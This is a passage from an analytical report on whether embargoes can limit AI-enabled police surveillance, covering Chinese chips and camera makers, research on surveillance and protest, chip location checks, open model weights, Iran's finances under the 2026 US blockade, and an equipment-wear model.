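word-pieces a second. An H200 delivers 4,800 gigabytes a second, so a 70-gigabyte model can produce at most about 69. Reaching that speed takes high-bandwidth memory, which consists of memory chips stacked on top of one another and placed beside the processor. Chinese firms bought large stocks of it before the ban of December 2024. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that the main Chinese memory maker, CXMT, could supply enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 of Huawei's best processors in 2026. Huawei has since announced memory of its own for its newest chip, the Ascend 950PR, but outsiders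 do not know how much of it the company can make.

Face recognition avoids this bottleneck. A good face-matching program may hold 65 million numbers, or 65 megabytes at one byte each. Running it 30 times a second requires reading about two gigabytes a second from memory, which an ordinary phone can do.

### What a police force could do with Chinese chips

Newer surveillance uses language models, which makes the two supply chains harder to separate. The Insider reports that Chinese companies once employed thousands of people to catch the sarcasm, homophones and upside-down images that defeated simple filters. Internet users wrote "river crab", for example, because in Chinese it sounds like "harmonisation", a euphemism for censorship. AI now does this work, The Insider says, while people train the systems and decide the most sensitive cases.

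A rough calculation shows how many chips such filtering might need. A model with *P* parameters, the numbers it stores, does about 2*P* operations for each word-piece it reads. If it has to read *T* word-pieces a day, and each chip does *r* useful operations a second, the number of chips is

$$N = \frac{2PT}{86{,}400\,r}.$$

Chip controls cannot stop China from filtering text. Users of WeChat, China's main messaging app, sent about 45 billion messages a day in 2018. Reading all of them with a seven-billion-parameter language model would take about 1,500 Huawei chips, assuming 20 word-pieces per message and 100 trillion useful operations a second per chip, about a third of its rated speed. Even ten times that number would be less than a tenth of a year's production on Kessler's low estimate.

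Video requires much more computing power. The Insider reports that China has more than 600 million street cameras. If the same model described one image a minute from each camera, at 250 word-pieces an image, it would need about 350,000 chips. That is more than Huawei could make in a year by the low estimate, and AI companies want the same chips. A shortage could therefore delay a system that interprets everything its cameras record, without affecting face matching. But the police could get much of the benefit by running the large model only on the few scenes that a simpler program flags, such as a crowd forming or someone unfolding a banner.

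### The camera makers after the blacklist

In October 2019 the United States blacklisted eight Chinese technology companies, including Hikvision, the world's largest maker of surveillance cameras, and the face-recognition firms SenseTime and Megvii. It accused them of taking part in the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. American companies have since needed a licence to sell them parts or software, and the government later barred new Hikvision models from the American market.

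Hikvision's revenue rose from about 50 billion yuan in 2018 to about 92 billion in 2024, according to its annual reports. It had stockpiled foreign chips and then moved to other suppliers. A different American measure, cutting Huawei off from TSMC in 2020, probably caused it more trouble, because Huawei's chip division had designed the processors in a large share of the world's security cameras. Other Chinese and Taiwanese designers took over most of that business within a few years.

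Hikvision's profit fell from nearly 17 billion yuan in 2021 to 12 billion in 2024. Over the same years, sales by the division that serves Chinese government customers, including the police, dropped from about 19 billion yuan to under 14 billion. Local governments were short of money after the property market collapsed, which seems to explain the drop better than the American blacklist, which had been in force since 2019. If so, an ordinary budget squeeze at home cut police orders more than American sanctions did.

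SenseTime did worse. Its revenue fell from 4.7 billion yuan in 2021 to 3.4 billion in 2023, and its city-surveillance business shrank from nearly half of the total to less than a tenth. The US Treasury also banned Americans from investing in SenseTime just before its share sale in 2021, but the company completed the sale within weeks, mostly with Chinese money. Megvii never managed to list its shares. These companies faced competition from Hikvision, which could build face recognition into its own cameras because the technology had become cheap and common. The blacklist also made it harder for them to raise money and sell abroad, but the Chinese police could still buy the technology.

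### Do the purchases reduce protest?

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the surveillance equipment works as the police hope. The researchers collected news reports of 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020, and nearly three million government contracts signed between 2013 and 2019. They identified 7,837 Chinese face-recognition companies and 28,023 contracts between these companies and the police or other security agencies. They then compared unrest and purchases each quarter in each prefecture, the level of government below the province.

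Police bought more AI after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, AI purchases in the next quarter rose by 0.20 standard deviations, and camera purchases by about 0.43. Something else, such as rapid growth, might have caused both the unrest and the spending. Beraja and colleagues therefore also looked only at unrest that they could predict from local weather on days when people were protesting elsewhere in China. Bad weather may keep people at home, but it gives the police no other obvious reason to buy AI. The estimated effect on AI purchases was then larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

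They could not measure the effect of AI on unrest by simply comparing prefectures, since the police buy most where they expect trouble. Instead they asked whether the kind of weather that usually comes with unrest had less effect where the police already owned more AI. If *A* is that stock, in standard deviations above or below the average, the estimated effect of such weather was about

$$0.92 - 0.23\,A.$$

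One standard deviation more AI therefore removed about a quarter of the effect. When Beraja and colleagues measured AI and cameras together, the reduction was more than half, although cameras alone made no difference. AI bought by hospitals, schools and banks had no clear effect either, which makes it less likely that prefectures with more police AI were calmer only because their governments were better run.

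This is the best available evidence that automated surveillance reduces protest, but it isn't conclusive. Beraja and colleagues' basic estimate narrowly misses statistical significance at the usual 5 percent level, though it reaches it once they adjust for differences in population. The contracts show what the police bought, not what they used, and the unrest data depend on news reports in a country that censors news. Beraja and colleagues reply that China has generally let the media cover local unrest, and that they found similar results for protests, demands and threats, which differ in political sensitivity. They do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's stability. Their data end before November 2022, when protests spread across cities with many surveillance cameras.

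They also found that a year after a police department bought AI, it hired fewer officers, and more of its recruits went to desk jobs instead of patrols. This bears more directly on how many people a ruler needs. Lower hiring doesn't necessarily mean a smaller force, and people still had to make the arrests. But the finding is rare direct evidence that a government has used machines to replace some of the people who could refuse its orders.

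The contracts helped the industry too. Two years after winning a first security contract from a prefecture with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of nearly half. It was also about three times as likely to start exporting.

### Selling surveillance to other rulers

In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) searched company announcements and news reports for international sales of face-recognition technology between 2008 and 2021. They found 1,636 deals. China was the exporter in 250 and the United States in 215. China sold to 83 of the world's 100 largest economies and the United States to 57.

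China was no more likely than other countries to sell a given buyer advanced goods such as robots and genetic technology, after adjusting for distance and the size of each economy. But it was 47 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI. It was also 22 points more likely to sell surveillance AI to autocracies and weak democracies than to established democracies, again relative to other advanced goods. American sales showed no such difference.

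Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI in years of greater unrest. When unrest was one standard deviation higher, the chance of a purchase rose by 7 to 10 percentage points. Purchases did not rise in the years before the unrest, and American sales did not follow the same pattern. But the lower estimate has a wide margin of error, and companies announce only some of their sales, so the data don't measure how much equipment was sold.

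Beraja and colleagues suggest that buying AI during unrest may help undemocratic governments last. Of 21 countries that bought more than the typical amount, one later became a full democracy, compared with five of the 23 that bought less. If the purchases had no effect, chance would produce a gap this large nearly one time in five. Governments that buy surveillance equipment under pressure are probably also tightening control in other ways.

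The average autocracy or weak democracy in the study made 8.5 deals for surveillance technology, only 2.2 of them with Chinese companies. An embargo joined by every democracy could therefore remove many suppliers. A ruler could probably still buy from China, the largest exporter, which would be outside the embargo and would have lost most of its competition.

The Insider reports that China already supplies Russia, Iran and North Korea with servers, processors and ready-made algorithms. Russia has also become a supplier, and NtechLab's face-recognition software, FindFace, has appeared in Iran. The Insider expects China to sell complete systems without any American parts once Huawei makes enough chips. This may happen soon for face recognition, which doesn't need the chips that are in short supply.

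Embargoed buyers get this help on poor terms, as the high prices Russia pays show. A ruler who uses Chinese cameras also depends on China for replacements and software updates, though Beijing has shown little interest in using that leverage to limit repression.

### Chips that report where they are

Some American officials and researchers want to build enforcement into the chips themselves. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to be able to confirm their location. In one design, a trusted server sends a chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the round trip. Signals in optical fibre travel at most about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply takes *t* milliseconds, the chip's distance in kilometres is therefore

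$$d \le 100\,t.$$

A chip that answers a server in Singapore within five milliseconds must be within 500 kilometres of it. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres away, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds. A chip's owner can make a reply slower but not faster, so the method can prove that a chip is near the server even if the owner is dishonest.

The Insider objects that security agencies keep such chips on networks with no outside connection, where no server can reach them. A chip that didn't respond would still be suspicious, and an inspector could ask the registered buyer to produce it, but by then it might have been in use in China for months. An owner who managed to extract the secret key could also have another machine in Singapore respond in the chip's place.

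Remote disabling would deal with chips that do not respond. A chip could need a new digital licence every few weeks and slow down or stop without one. This would let the sender stop equipment that the target has already installed, which no embargo has been able to do so far.

It would also allow anyone who stole the keys used to issue the licences to shut down hospitals and banks around the world, and a programming mistake could do the same. Nvidia has argued against kill switches on these grounds. Kill switches would also drive customers away. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in the H20 chip, and Nvidia denied building any. A law requiring such a feature would confirm the suspicion and give foreign governments a good reason to buy from Huawei instead.

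Neither measure would affect the chips that China already has unless their makers could add the feature through a software update, which air-gapped machines would not receive. Nor would either measure cover Chinese-made chips, including those in most of the cameras that China exports. Location checks could still make it harder to divert the newest Nvidia chips, which matter for training large models.

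### Software that anyone can copy

An AI model is a file of numbers called weights. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own computers and can refuse a customer. In February 2026, according to The Insider, OpenAI cut off a user who had tried to use ChatGPT in a Chinese smear campaign against Japan's prime minister. The campaign also used DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models whose developers publish the weights. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can run the model on their own computers, and the developer cannot revoke access.

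A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up about a terabyte, so it fits on a drive the size of a phone. Customs officers have no realistic way to stop people from smuggling such a drive. The file needs no spare parts, and one copy can serve every police department in a country that has the chips to run it.

An embargo on closed models alone would therefore deny a ruler only their lead over the best open ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put that lead at about four months in May 2026. The figure measures general ability, and much police work, such as summarising informers' reports or searching transcripts of phone calls, doesn't need the newest model. The gap could widen if Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models, but copies of the existing ones would remain.

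The United States has barely tried to control AI model weights. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but it exempted open ones. The government never enforced it and formally withdrew it in the November 2026 rule.

Singh reports that US policymakers have discussed restricting Chinese open models. This would mainly affect Americans. According to The Insider, models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Z.ai grew from 4 percent of usage on OpenRouter, an American marketplace for AI models, in January 2025 to 21 percent by June 2026. A ban might shut these models out of that market, but a police ministry in Tehran or Minsk could keep using copies it had already downloaded.

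## Iran, 2026: a naval blockade of a government short of money for wages

China could refuse American chips because it makes most of what its police need. Iran, by contrast, pays for its imports mainly with oil, and for much of 2026 the US Navy has blocked its oil exports by sea. This is the closest recent test of whether security forces keep serving after a government loses its main foreign income. The test is imperfect because the United States and Israel have also bombed Iran, and because Iran kept earning money from oil for months after its tankers stopped sailing.

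### From the January killings to the November task force

Protests over prices began in December 2025 and reached every province by January. On 8 and 9 January the government cut off the internet and its forces opened fire. Hindustan Times' *The 48 Hours When Iran’s Future Hung in the Balance*, a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes snipers in high buildings, heavy machine guns, and gunmen on motorcycles who executed some of the people left behind when crowds scattered. The Straits Times' *US-Israeli war created ‘horrific’ situation for Iranians* gives three counts of the dead: 7,007 from a human rights group in the United States, 4,200 from one in Norway, and more than 3,000 from the Iranian government, which blames foreign powers for the violence. Both groups call their figures minimums. Anastasopoulos and Lian thought a toll of more than thirty thousand was possible, which is far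 above both groups' counts, and nobody can check it without access to burial records.

Food prices had risen 72 percent by the end of 2025, so many of the men who fired on the protesters probably shared their complaints about money, but they still obeyed orders.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, whose son Mojtaba succeeded him. President Trump called for the government's overthrow. On 8 April a truce ended 40 days of strikes, according to Infobae's *Irán ejecuta a casi dos personas por semana* (2026). Talks in Islamabad then failed to produce a settlement, while Iran kept the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf, effectively closed. The United States retaliated by blockading Iran's ports, starting on 13 April according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa.

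The Navy lifted the blockade in June under a preliminary agreement, but the agreement soon collapsed and the Navy restored the blockade on 14 July. In August the United States began a wider economic campaign, Operation Economic Outcast. AFP's *‘Break the blockade’* reports that by late autumn the pressure also included new sanctions on travel and trade links. On 7 November the US military announced a task force to restrict trade over Iran's land borders and the Caspian Sea (Stewart 2026, *Expanding on naval blockade, US military looks to restrict Iranian land commerce*). Washington was also targeting flights. The stated aim was now narrower than in February. The Trump administration hoped that the loss of oil income would make Iran accept US terms on nuclear and regional questions.

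The blockade covers the whole Iranian coast. Ships bound for other countries may pass through Hormuz, and humanitarian cargoes may enter Iran after an inspection. US forces had turned back 135 ships by 12 October (Hilotin, *135 ships turned around as US ramps up naval blockade of Iran*). On 26 November they disabled a cargo ship that had left the port of Bandar Abbas. The next day, Iran's navy commander claimed that the ports were working fully, according to Iranian state television (Press TV, *Iran’s Navy commander says ports fully operational despite enemy blockade*, 2026). Oil shipping data contradict his claim. The blockade was still in force on 4 December, according to *Iran Shipping Update* (2026) by UANI, an American group that campaigns for pressure on Iran.

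### Oil that had already left

Before the war, Iran kept about 135 million barrels of oil on tankers outside its waters, many of them near Malaysia and Singapore. World Israel News' *Iran loses major revenue stream as overseas oil stockpile runs out* (2026), which draws on the Wall Street Journal and the shipping analysts Kpler, values this oil at at least $10 billion, or about $75 a barrel. The oil was outside the blockade, so Chinese refineries could keep buying it. Iran built the stock back up to about 90 million barrels during the pause in June and July, but by 5 October less than one million remained.

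That is a fall of about 89 million barrels in 83 days, so Iran was still delivering slightly more than a million barrels a day, about half its March exports, although the blockade let almost no crude out. The last cargoes reached China by mid-October. Buyers pay some time after delivery, and Ma (2026), in *Iran is running out of money and can't even pay its troops*, expects the final payments to arrive as late as December. January 2027 may therefore be the first month of the blockade in which Iran earns almost nothing from crude oil. The government was still receiving oil money when the reports of collapse appeared in October.

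US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs the blockade, says it has prevented at least $25 billion of exports. Its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, gave the figure on 16 October, when the blockade had been in force for about 155 days. At March's rate of 2 million barrels a day, Iran would have exported some 310 million barrels in that time, worth about $25 billion at $80 a barrel. The figure is a reasonable estimate of the value of the oil that did not leave, but it overstates the income Iran had lost by then, because the tankers abroad brought in more than $6 billion after July alone.

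| Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian oil on tankers beyond the blockade | About 90 million barrels, July | Under 1 million barrels, 5 October |
| Seaborne exports of oil and condensate | About 2 million barrels a day, March | None recorded, September |
| Rials to the dollar | About 1 million, autumn 2025 | 3 million, late November |
| Annual rise in food prices | 72%, end of 2025 | Over 110%, November |

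The export figures come from Fakti.bg's *Iran*, a Bulgarian news summary, which also puts Iran's oil output at about 1.8 million barrels a day. Much of that goes to domestic refineries. Shipping sources told Reuters that some liquefied gas and jet fuel has also got past the fleet since July.

Oil normally provides 30 to 40 percent of government revenue. Consumer prices rose 85.8 percent in the year to 21 November, according to the government. On 20 November President Masoud Pezeshkian said on television, "We have no money." A month earlier the central bank governor had called predictions of collapse an illusion, but he was speaking to foreign financiers in Bangkok and had reason to sound calm.

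Ordinary Iranians are losing subsidies because the government is short of money. A Wall Street Journal report from late November, republished by Hindustan Times, describes cuts to subsidised flour and bread in seven of the 31 provinces, higher petrol prices, and power cuts of up to two hours a day in some places. It is unclear whether politics influenced the choice of provinces, as it influenced where Venezuela cut power. A Tehran resident in his seventies paid seven times the subsidised price for a loaf of flatbread. The average pension was worth $64 a month.

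The blockade did not cause all of this. Wartime damage to gas fields caused the power cuts, and the rial was already falling fast before American warships began stopping tankers. The government had also delayed economic reforms for years. But the blockade stopped nearly all of Iran's seaborne crude sales, which had last happened in the early 1950s, when a British-led boycott followed the nationalisation of its oil industry.

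### Are the Guards going unpaid?

The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (the Guards) is Iran's most powerful armed force. It defends the government at home, fights abroad, runs a business empire and controls the Basij, a volunteer militia. If its men stopped obeying, the government would probably fall. Most of the people who report that the Guards are no longer being paid have an interest in the government's fall.

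Cooper said on 16 October that the Guards were not paying their troops, and that Iran was also withholding wages and pensions in energy, manufacturing and construction. He presumably has intelligence that outsiders lack, but he was also vouching for his own operation. In *Iran delays salaries for IRGC under weight of US pressure*, published in The Algemeiner, an American newspaper that covers Jewish and Israeli affairs, Ali (2026) reported months of delay. Her direct evidence about the Guards was the family of one member. The Yeshiva World's *IRAN IN CRISIS* relays a claim by Israel's Channel 14 that some Guards have left because their pay no longer covers basic expenses. That claim rests on a single unnamed source in Iran and concerns low pay rather than unpaid wages.

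The most detailed account came from Iran International, an exile broadcaster hostile to the government. *Pay delays hit Iran security units as morale declines* (2026) reported that the Special Units Command, which puts down riots, had received notice of late wages for the third time that year. It said some of the unit's men then refused to attend pro-government gatherings, which disrupted deployments in several large cities. The report named the unit, the day and the consequence, so other reporters could in principle check it. It appeared on 17 March, four weeks before the blockade began. If it is accurate, the war and a crisis at the state-owned Bank Sepah had already disrupted police pay by then, and the police still kept order through the following eight months.

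Iran International also reported that some senior commanders accused the Guards of using the bank's troubles to weaken the police. The accusation may be false, but Saddam Hussein did favour his most trusted forces when money was short.

Some units have probably been paid late, since the president admits that the money has run out and retired officials have protested openly over missing pensions. The claim that the Guards as a whole have gone without wages has much less support, and none of these sources documents mass desertion. Guards and their families have strong reasons to keep quiet, so their silence is weak evidence either way. RFE/RL's *'Afraid To Talk'* reports that security officials were warning Iranians in June not to speak to American-funded media, and Reason's *How the war made journalism harder in Iran* (2026) describes a continuing crackdown on people who deal with foreign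 reporters.

### What a late wage is worth

Inflation hurts a soldier even if his pay arrives on time. If prices rise at a yearly rate π, then a wage that was fixed *t* months ago is worth

$$\frac{1}{(1+\pi)^{t/12}}$$

of what it could buy when it was set. At 85.8 percent inflation, a wage that arrives three months late has lost about 14 percent of its value. A wage that nobody has raised for a year has lost 46 percent. Unless the late money never comes, then, a man loses more from an old pay scale than from a slow paymaster.

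The government could afford to protect these men's wages. If it has half a million people in its security forces and pays each of them $150 a month, more than twice the average pension, the bill would be $900 million a year. Both the headcount and the wage are guesses. That is less than 2 percent of what a year of oil exports at March's rate would earn at $75 a barrel. The government also pays them in rials, which it can print. Printing more raises inflation for everyone, but the government chooses who gets the new money. If large numbers of Guards did go unpaid, the cause was more likely failing banks, theft by commanders or a bad decision about priorities than a lack of money.

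Senior officers depend less on wages. La Opinión's *Irán* (2026) relays an investigation by the German broadcaster DW, which interviewed a former special forces commander it calls Omid. He described cash incentives, lucrative contracts for officers' own companies, and closed housing estates with their own schools, hospitals and mosques. DW confirmed his identity and much of his account, and a second senior defector backed up key details. Living only among colleagues makes it harder for officers to plot, and an officer who deserts would lose his family's home and his children's school as well as his salary.

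### Unpaid men in Iraq

Iran also supports armed groups abroad, and their pay is a separate sign of whether it is short of money. *Iran's Financial Woes Hit Iraqi Militia Paychecks* (Hussein, 2026) reported in November that most fighters in three Iraqi militias allied with Iran had received nothing for at least two months. Its five sources were three fighters and relatives of two others. The minority of fighters who are also on the Iraqi government's payroll were still receiving their money.

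Hussein's outlet, Alhurra, is American-funded, so it is not neutral. But the sources were describing their own households, and the contrast between the two payrolls is hard to explain unless the Iranian money had stopped coming or the faction leaders had kept it. Alhurra also mentions reports that leaders diverted the wages to the Guards, which would suggest that Tehran still controlled its payroll and was cutting its foreign allies' pay to protect its own men's.

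The unpaid wages also matter inside Iran. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, foreign Shia militias helped put down the January revolt. Their fighters have no relatives in an Iranian crowd, which makes them useful if Iranian police hesitate. A ruler who stops paying them loses some of that protection.

### Protests without a revolt

The Wall Street Journal found no sign of widespread dissent in late November, though people grumbled openly in Tehran's markets and many groups were protesting separately. Bakers demonstrated over flour, and teachers and retired telephone workers over pay. After a crash killed 13 petrochemical workers in Abadan, union members shouted anti-government slogans, and the authorities later detained at least 12 of them. Kia (2026) reports in *Iran’s Pensioners Target IRGC Economic Privileges as Financial Pressures Deepen* that pensioners protested on 30 November against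 companies linked to the Guards. Kia writes for an exiled opposition group that wants to replace the government, but the protest is easy to believe because the Journal describes similar ones.

A deputy interior minister said that officials allow marches about living conditions, and called the marchers' demands natural. This policy is sensible for a government that can't meet those demands, because pensioners who are allowed to complain about bread have less reason to join people who want a revolution, and the police can concentrate on the revolutionaries.

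Violence is more serious in the south-east, where separatist militants have stepped up attacks on the security forces. But Iran has fought insurgents there for decades, and they have little following in the big cities.

Economic pain in Iran has also given opponents of compromise a popular cause, although governments that impose sanctions or blockades usually hope it will strengthen the members of the elite who favour compromise. Pezeshkian's loudest critics are hard-liners who object to his subsidy cuts and want to escalate the war, and some of them want a nuclear weapon. In November a group of women in burial shrouds demonstrated outside the Guards' headquarters because they thought the force had not hit back hard enough.

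### Five thousand agencies with one address

The blockade has restricted Iran's oil exports more than its military imports. Khaleej Times' *Iran's hidden web of military agencies* (2026) carries a Reuters investigation of more than 5,000 procurement agencies, each named MOD followed by a number and registered at the Defence Ministry's address in Tehran. Reuters found that the network had imported at least $2 billion in hardware, explosives and heavy trucks since January 2025, and that no Western government appeared to have sanctioned any of the numbered agencies in the documents it reviewed.

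The network avoids sanctions by keeping money from crossing borders. Middlemen called trustees sell Iranian oil abroad and hold the proceeds in foreign banks. When an agency orders something, a trustee pays the supplier from one of these accounts and ships the goods to Iran, so a bank in New York or Frankfurt has no payment to Iran to detect. In the customs records, 97 percent of the shipments Reuters reviewed are marked as settled "without currency transfer".

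The goods came by ship across the Caspian from Russia, by lorry from Central Asia and by freight plane from China, routes that a fleet off Iran's southern coast can't close. They included detonators, ingredients for rocket fuel, aircraft engine parts, and machine tools that Iran could use to make more weapons itself. China's foreign ministry said it knew nothing about this, and Trump wrote on 12 October that he did not believe China or Russia was helping Iran.

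Reuters checked some of the roughly 19,000 import records against shipping documents, footage and state media. Some of its other material came from a website of leaked documents whose owners it could not identify, and its partner was an Israeli-American consultancy. Four outside specialists thought the findings were sound. A bigger limitation is that the import data end in June 2026, so they cover at most about two months of the blockade and none of the period since July. The data are strong evidence that Iran had built routes a navy could not reach, but they cannot show how much still arrives.

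The blockade might eventually affect these imports, because oil sales have to refill the trustees' accounts that pay for them. But the purchases cost only $2 billion over 18 months. That is about $110 million a month, or the price of 50,000 barrels of oil a day, one-fortieth of what Iran exported in March. Sales of gas, jet fuel and oil sent overland could cover that amount even if they fell far short of replacing exports by tanker.

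Task Force Iron Gate, which CENTCOM created in November to close the land and Caspian routes, has about 20 staff in Tampa, Florida. Fakti.bg's *Will “Iron Gate” succeed in tightening the blockade on Iran* says the staff coordinate intelligence and cannot search ships on the Caspian or lorries in Turkmenistan. They have to persuade other governments, banks and firms to stop the trade, and the threat of sanctions has little effect on a Russian company already under them. Press TV's *Task Force Iron Gate* (2026) claims that Iran's neighbours are eager to trade more. Iranian state television would claim this even if it were false, but the goods that evaded the embargo on Iraq also mostly crossed land borders, and Iran has land borders with seven countries.

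None of the purchases Reuters describes was obviously for the police, apart from trucks that any force could use. But at least two commanders whom Washington accuses of abuses against protesters appeared in the network's records.

### Face recognition and the men who knock on doors

Iran acquired its best-documented surveillance software long before the blockade. In 2019 an Iranian company, Rasadco, bought the Russian face-recognition program FindFace, and a successor company resold it to buyers including organisations linked to the Guards and the intelligence ministry, according to The Insider's *Investigation finds Iran secretly acquired the Russian facial recognition system FindFace*. The program was already running in Iran when the European Union sanctioned its developer, NtechLab.

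*Proteste im Iran*, by Munzinger, Obermaier and Tanriverdi, describes leaked footage from a Tehran metro station beside the Grand Bazaar. Software draws a green square around each passing face and stores a cropped picture, which officials can compare with passport photographs. An insider told the reporters that every military and intelligence agency, down to the volunteer militias, could use the system and that nobody could escape it any longer. The recent protests nonetheless began in the same district, so the cameras did not deter everyone.

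They may have been more useful afterwards. Nima Fatemi, an Iranian researcher quoted in Mediafax's *Recunoaștere facială rusească*, says that the authorities once had to send all their forces into the street to deal with a protest. Now they can film it, collect the videos that people post, and arrest participants later, when interrogators are free. If the software identified 50,000 people and interrogators could handle 500 a day, the work would take a hundred days, but a few thousand trusted officers could do it. The ruler would not need a whole army to obey him on one particular night, when mass disobedience would be most dangerous.

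In January he still needed that army, because the crowds were too large to control through later arrests and thousands of men had to shoot. Cutting off the internet took far fewer people. It kept protesters from coordinating and hid the killings, but it also delayed the uploads that police use to identify faces.

The wartime repression has required a great deal of labour. Reuters' *Iran's wartime hunt for protesters at home and abroad* (2026), based on interviews with more than 75 people, calls it the fiercest in decades. Officers dragged a 15-year-old from his bed and later showed him blindfolded in a confession video. They repeatedly visited the family home of a young woman in Istanbul to pass on threats about her Instagram posts, work that took people even if software could find the posts. Police jailed a student for filming protests, and interrogators later accused the student of taking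 part in a killing.

The courts also needed staff. Infobae reports a count by Iran International of 70 executions in political and security cases between 7 January and 5 October, half of them linked to the January protests. A further 194 people were under sentence of death. Street patrols also need drivers, gunners and petrol. Amnesty International's lead researcher on Iran says the patrols include pick-up trucks with mounted machine guns.

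Iran also asks the public to help with surveillance. In September it opened a portal where loyalists can report dissidents abroad (The National, *Iran begins new push to 'identify and punish traitors' living abroad*, 2026). AlKetbi, citing the news site IranWire, reports in *The Iranian regime's cure for the homesick* that the portal's operators claim to have monitored 1,600 people, 600 of them after tips from the public. The operators have a reason to exaggerate, but the request for tips suggests that the government does not believe its software has caught everyone.

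Iran's enemies have also used the cameras. The Insider, citing the Financial Times, reports that Israeli intelligence tapped Tehran's street cameras for years, including one that overlooked a car park near Khamenei's residence. The footage showed when his guards worked and which routes they drove, which helped Israel plan his killing. Israel did more damage by watching through the cameras than an embargo would have done by keeping them out of Iran.

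There is no public evidence that the blockade has disabled any Iranian camera. Batteries can cover power cuts of two hours a day, and the software can keep matching faces without anything from abroad.

### Cracking or muddling through in 2027

Those who expect the government to give way mainly cite the timing of its oil income. The last oil payments should arrive around December, and after that wages, subsidies and imports will all compete for Iran's other income. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, predicts that the economy will shrink by more than 25 percent in the year to March 2027 and says that the Guards themselves are talking about a collapse, but he is a party to the conflict. Ali Vaez, an outside analyst at the International Crisis Group, also thinks Iran has only been postponing a crisis, though he is struck by how long it has managed to do so.

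If this view is right, outsiders should be able to recognise signs of it in the first half of 2027. Units in Tehran would repeatedly go unpaid, and their men would talk about it despite the risk. Riot police would fail to turn up at a protest, as Iran International says some failed to turn up at a rally in March. The bakers, teachers and pensioners who now march separately would begin to march together.

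The war could also cause a collapse. Iranian commanders have threatened to break the blockade by force. Trita Parsi of the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint, told AFP that an attempt could lead to fighting in which Iran's leaders lost control of the economy and of security at home. He doubts that Iran's leaders will try before they see what the Democrats, who won Congress in November, do after taking control in January.

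Esfandyar Batmanghelidj, who runs an economic think tank in London, makes the opposing case. He told the Journal that the best Iran can do is muddle through, possibly until the American administration changes in January 2029. On this view, 2027 would look like the autumn of 2026, but poorer. The government would cut subsidies a few provinces at a time, print rials, and pay its forces late but ahead of everyone else. It would tolerate small protests about prices while hanging people over the events of January. US intelligence seems to hold a related view. Fakti.bg's *US Expands Iran Blockade to Overland Trade*, citing Reuters, reports that US intelligence assessments conclude new strikes would not bring the government down.

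The second case looks stronger for 2027. Iran's forces passed a severe test of obedience in January, and paying them would take only a small part of the country's former earnings. The main reason for doubt is that the Islamic Republic has never gone a full year without selling crude by sea. Iraq sold almost none by sea for the first six years of its embargo and its dictator stayed in power, but he had oil buyers just across the border, and no foreign air force was killing his senior commanders.

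American politics may end the blockade early. Voters turned against the Republicans partly because of the war, and the new Congress could refuse to fund the war. If the blockade ended in the spring, Iran would have gone only three or four months without oil income. It could resume shipping oil to China within weeks, although some Chinese refiners have already turned to suppliers in Brazil and West Africa.

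## How long could automated police and surveillance run under an embargo?

The blockade of Iran has lasted only months, too short a time to show how fast police equipment wears out. No one has yet tried to wear down a police force made up mostly of machines. To estimate how long such a force could last, it helps to imagine a regime and apply the failure rates of similar equipment elsewhere.

Suppose a ruler governs 50 million people and has replaced most of his police with machines. In this example, whose figures are invented, he has a million street cameras, 5,000 drones, and a few guarded data centres holding 10,000 accelerators, the processors that run AI programs. He also has 1,000 armed ground robots that replace riot police. No police force has such robots today. Cables, switches and phone masts connect the system, which also needs batteries, electricity, software and repairs. A coalition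 of states then bans the sale of all these goods and services to him.

Shortages would affect some parts of an automated police system sooner than others. A data centre without electricity stops as soon as its backup power runs out. Cameras, chips and drones keep working after imports stop, but their number falls as they break. Software doesn't wear out, although its supplier may be able to switch it off.

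### A stock that wears out

Let *S* be the working stock of one kind of equipment, as a percentage of what the ruler had when the embargo began. Each year a share *w* of it, the wear-out rate, breaks for good, and an amount *r* arrives through leakage. The stock then changes at the rate

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = r - wS.$$

As the stock shrinks, fewer machines break each year, so it settles towards *r*/*w*, the level at which smuggled replacements match the losses. If *S*₀ is the starting stock and *M* is the least the police can manage with, the time until they fall short is

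$$T = \frac{1}{w}\ln\!\left(\frac{S_0 - r/w}{M - r/w}\right).$$

If *r*/*w* is at least as large as *M*, the stock never falls below the minimum.

This example assumes the police need 40 percent of their original equipment. If servers wear out at a rate of 0.1 a year, the police have enough for 9.2 years without smuggling, or 13.9 years if smugglers replace 2 percent of the original stock each year. If smugglers replace 4 percent, the police have enough servers indefinitely. Drones that wear out at a rate of 0.5 a year last only 1.8 years without smuggling. Replacing 4 percent a year extends that to only 2.1 years, because far more drones crash than are replaced.

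The model treats *M* as a sharp cutoff, but a force with 39 percent of its cameras is hardly worse off than one with 41 percent, so *M* is only approximate. The model also assumes a constant failure rate, although real equipment fails more often when it is new and when it is old.

### How fast accelerators fail

One of the longest public records comes from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran for nearly seven years until 2019. *SSH-Net* (2026), a paper on predicting equipment failures, analyses 19,319 of Titan's graphics processors (GPUs), the most common kind of accelerator. Of these, 4,220 failed at least once, either through a memory error the hardware could not correct or by losing contact with the rest of the computer. Assuming a steady failure rate, *w* is about 0.035.

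This figure may be too high, because some of those GPUs would have worked again after a restart. It may also be too low. The full records cover more than 30,000 GPUs, but the machine had room for only about 19,200, so its operators must have brought in roughly 11,000 more, or about 8 percent of the machine's GPUs a year. Some of these replacements were probably precautionary, but an embargo would have stopped them all.

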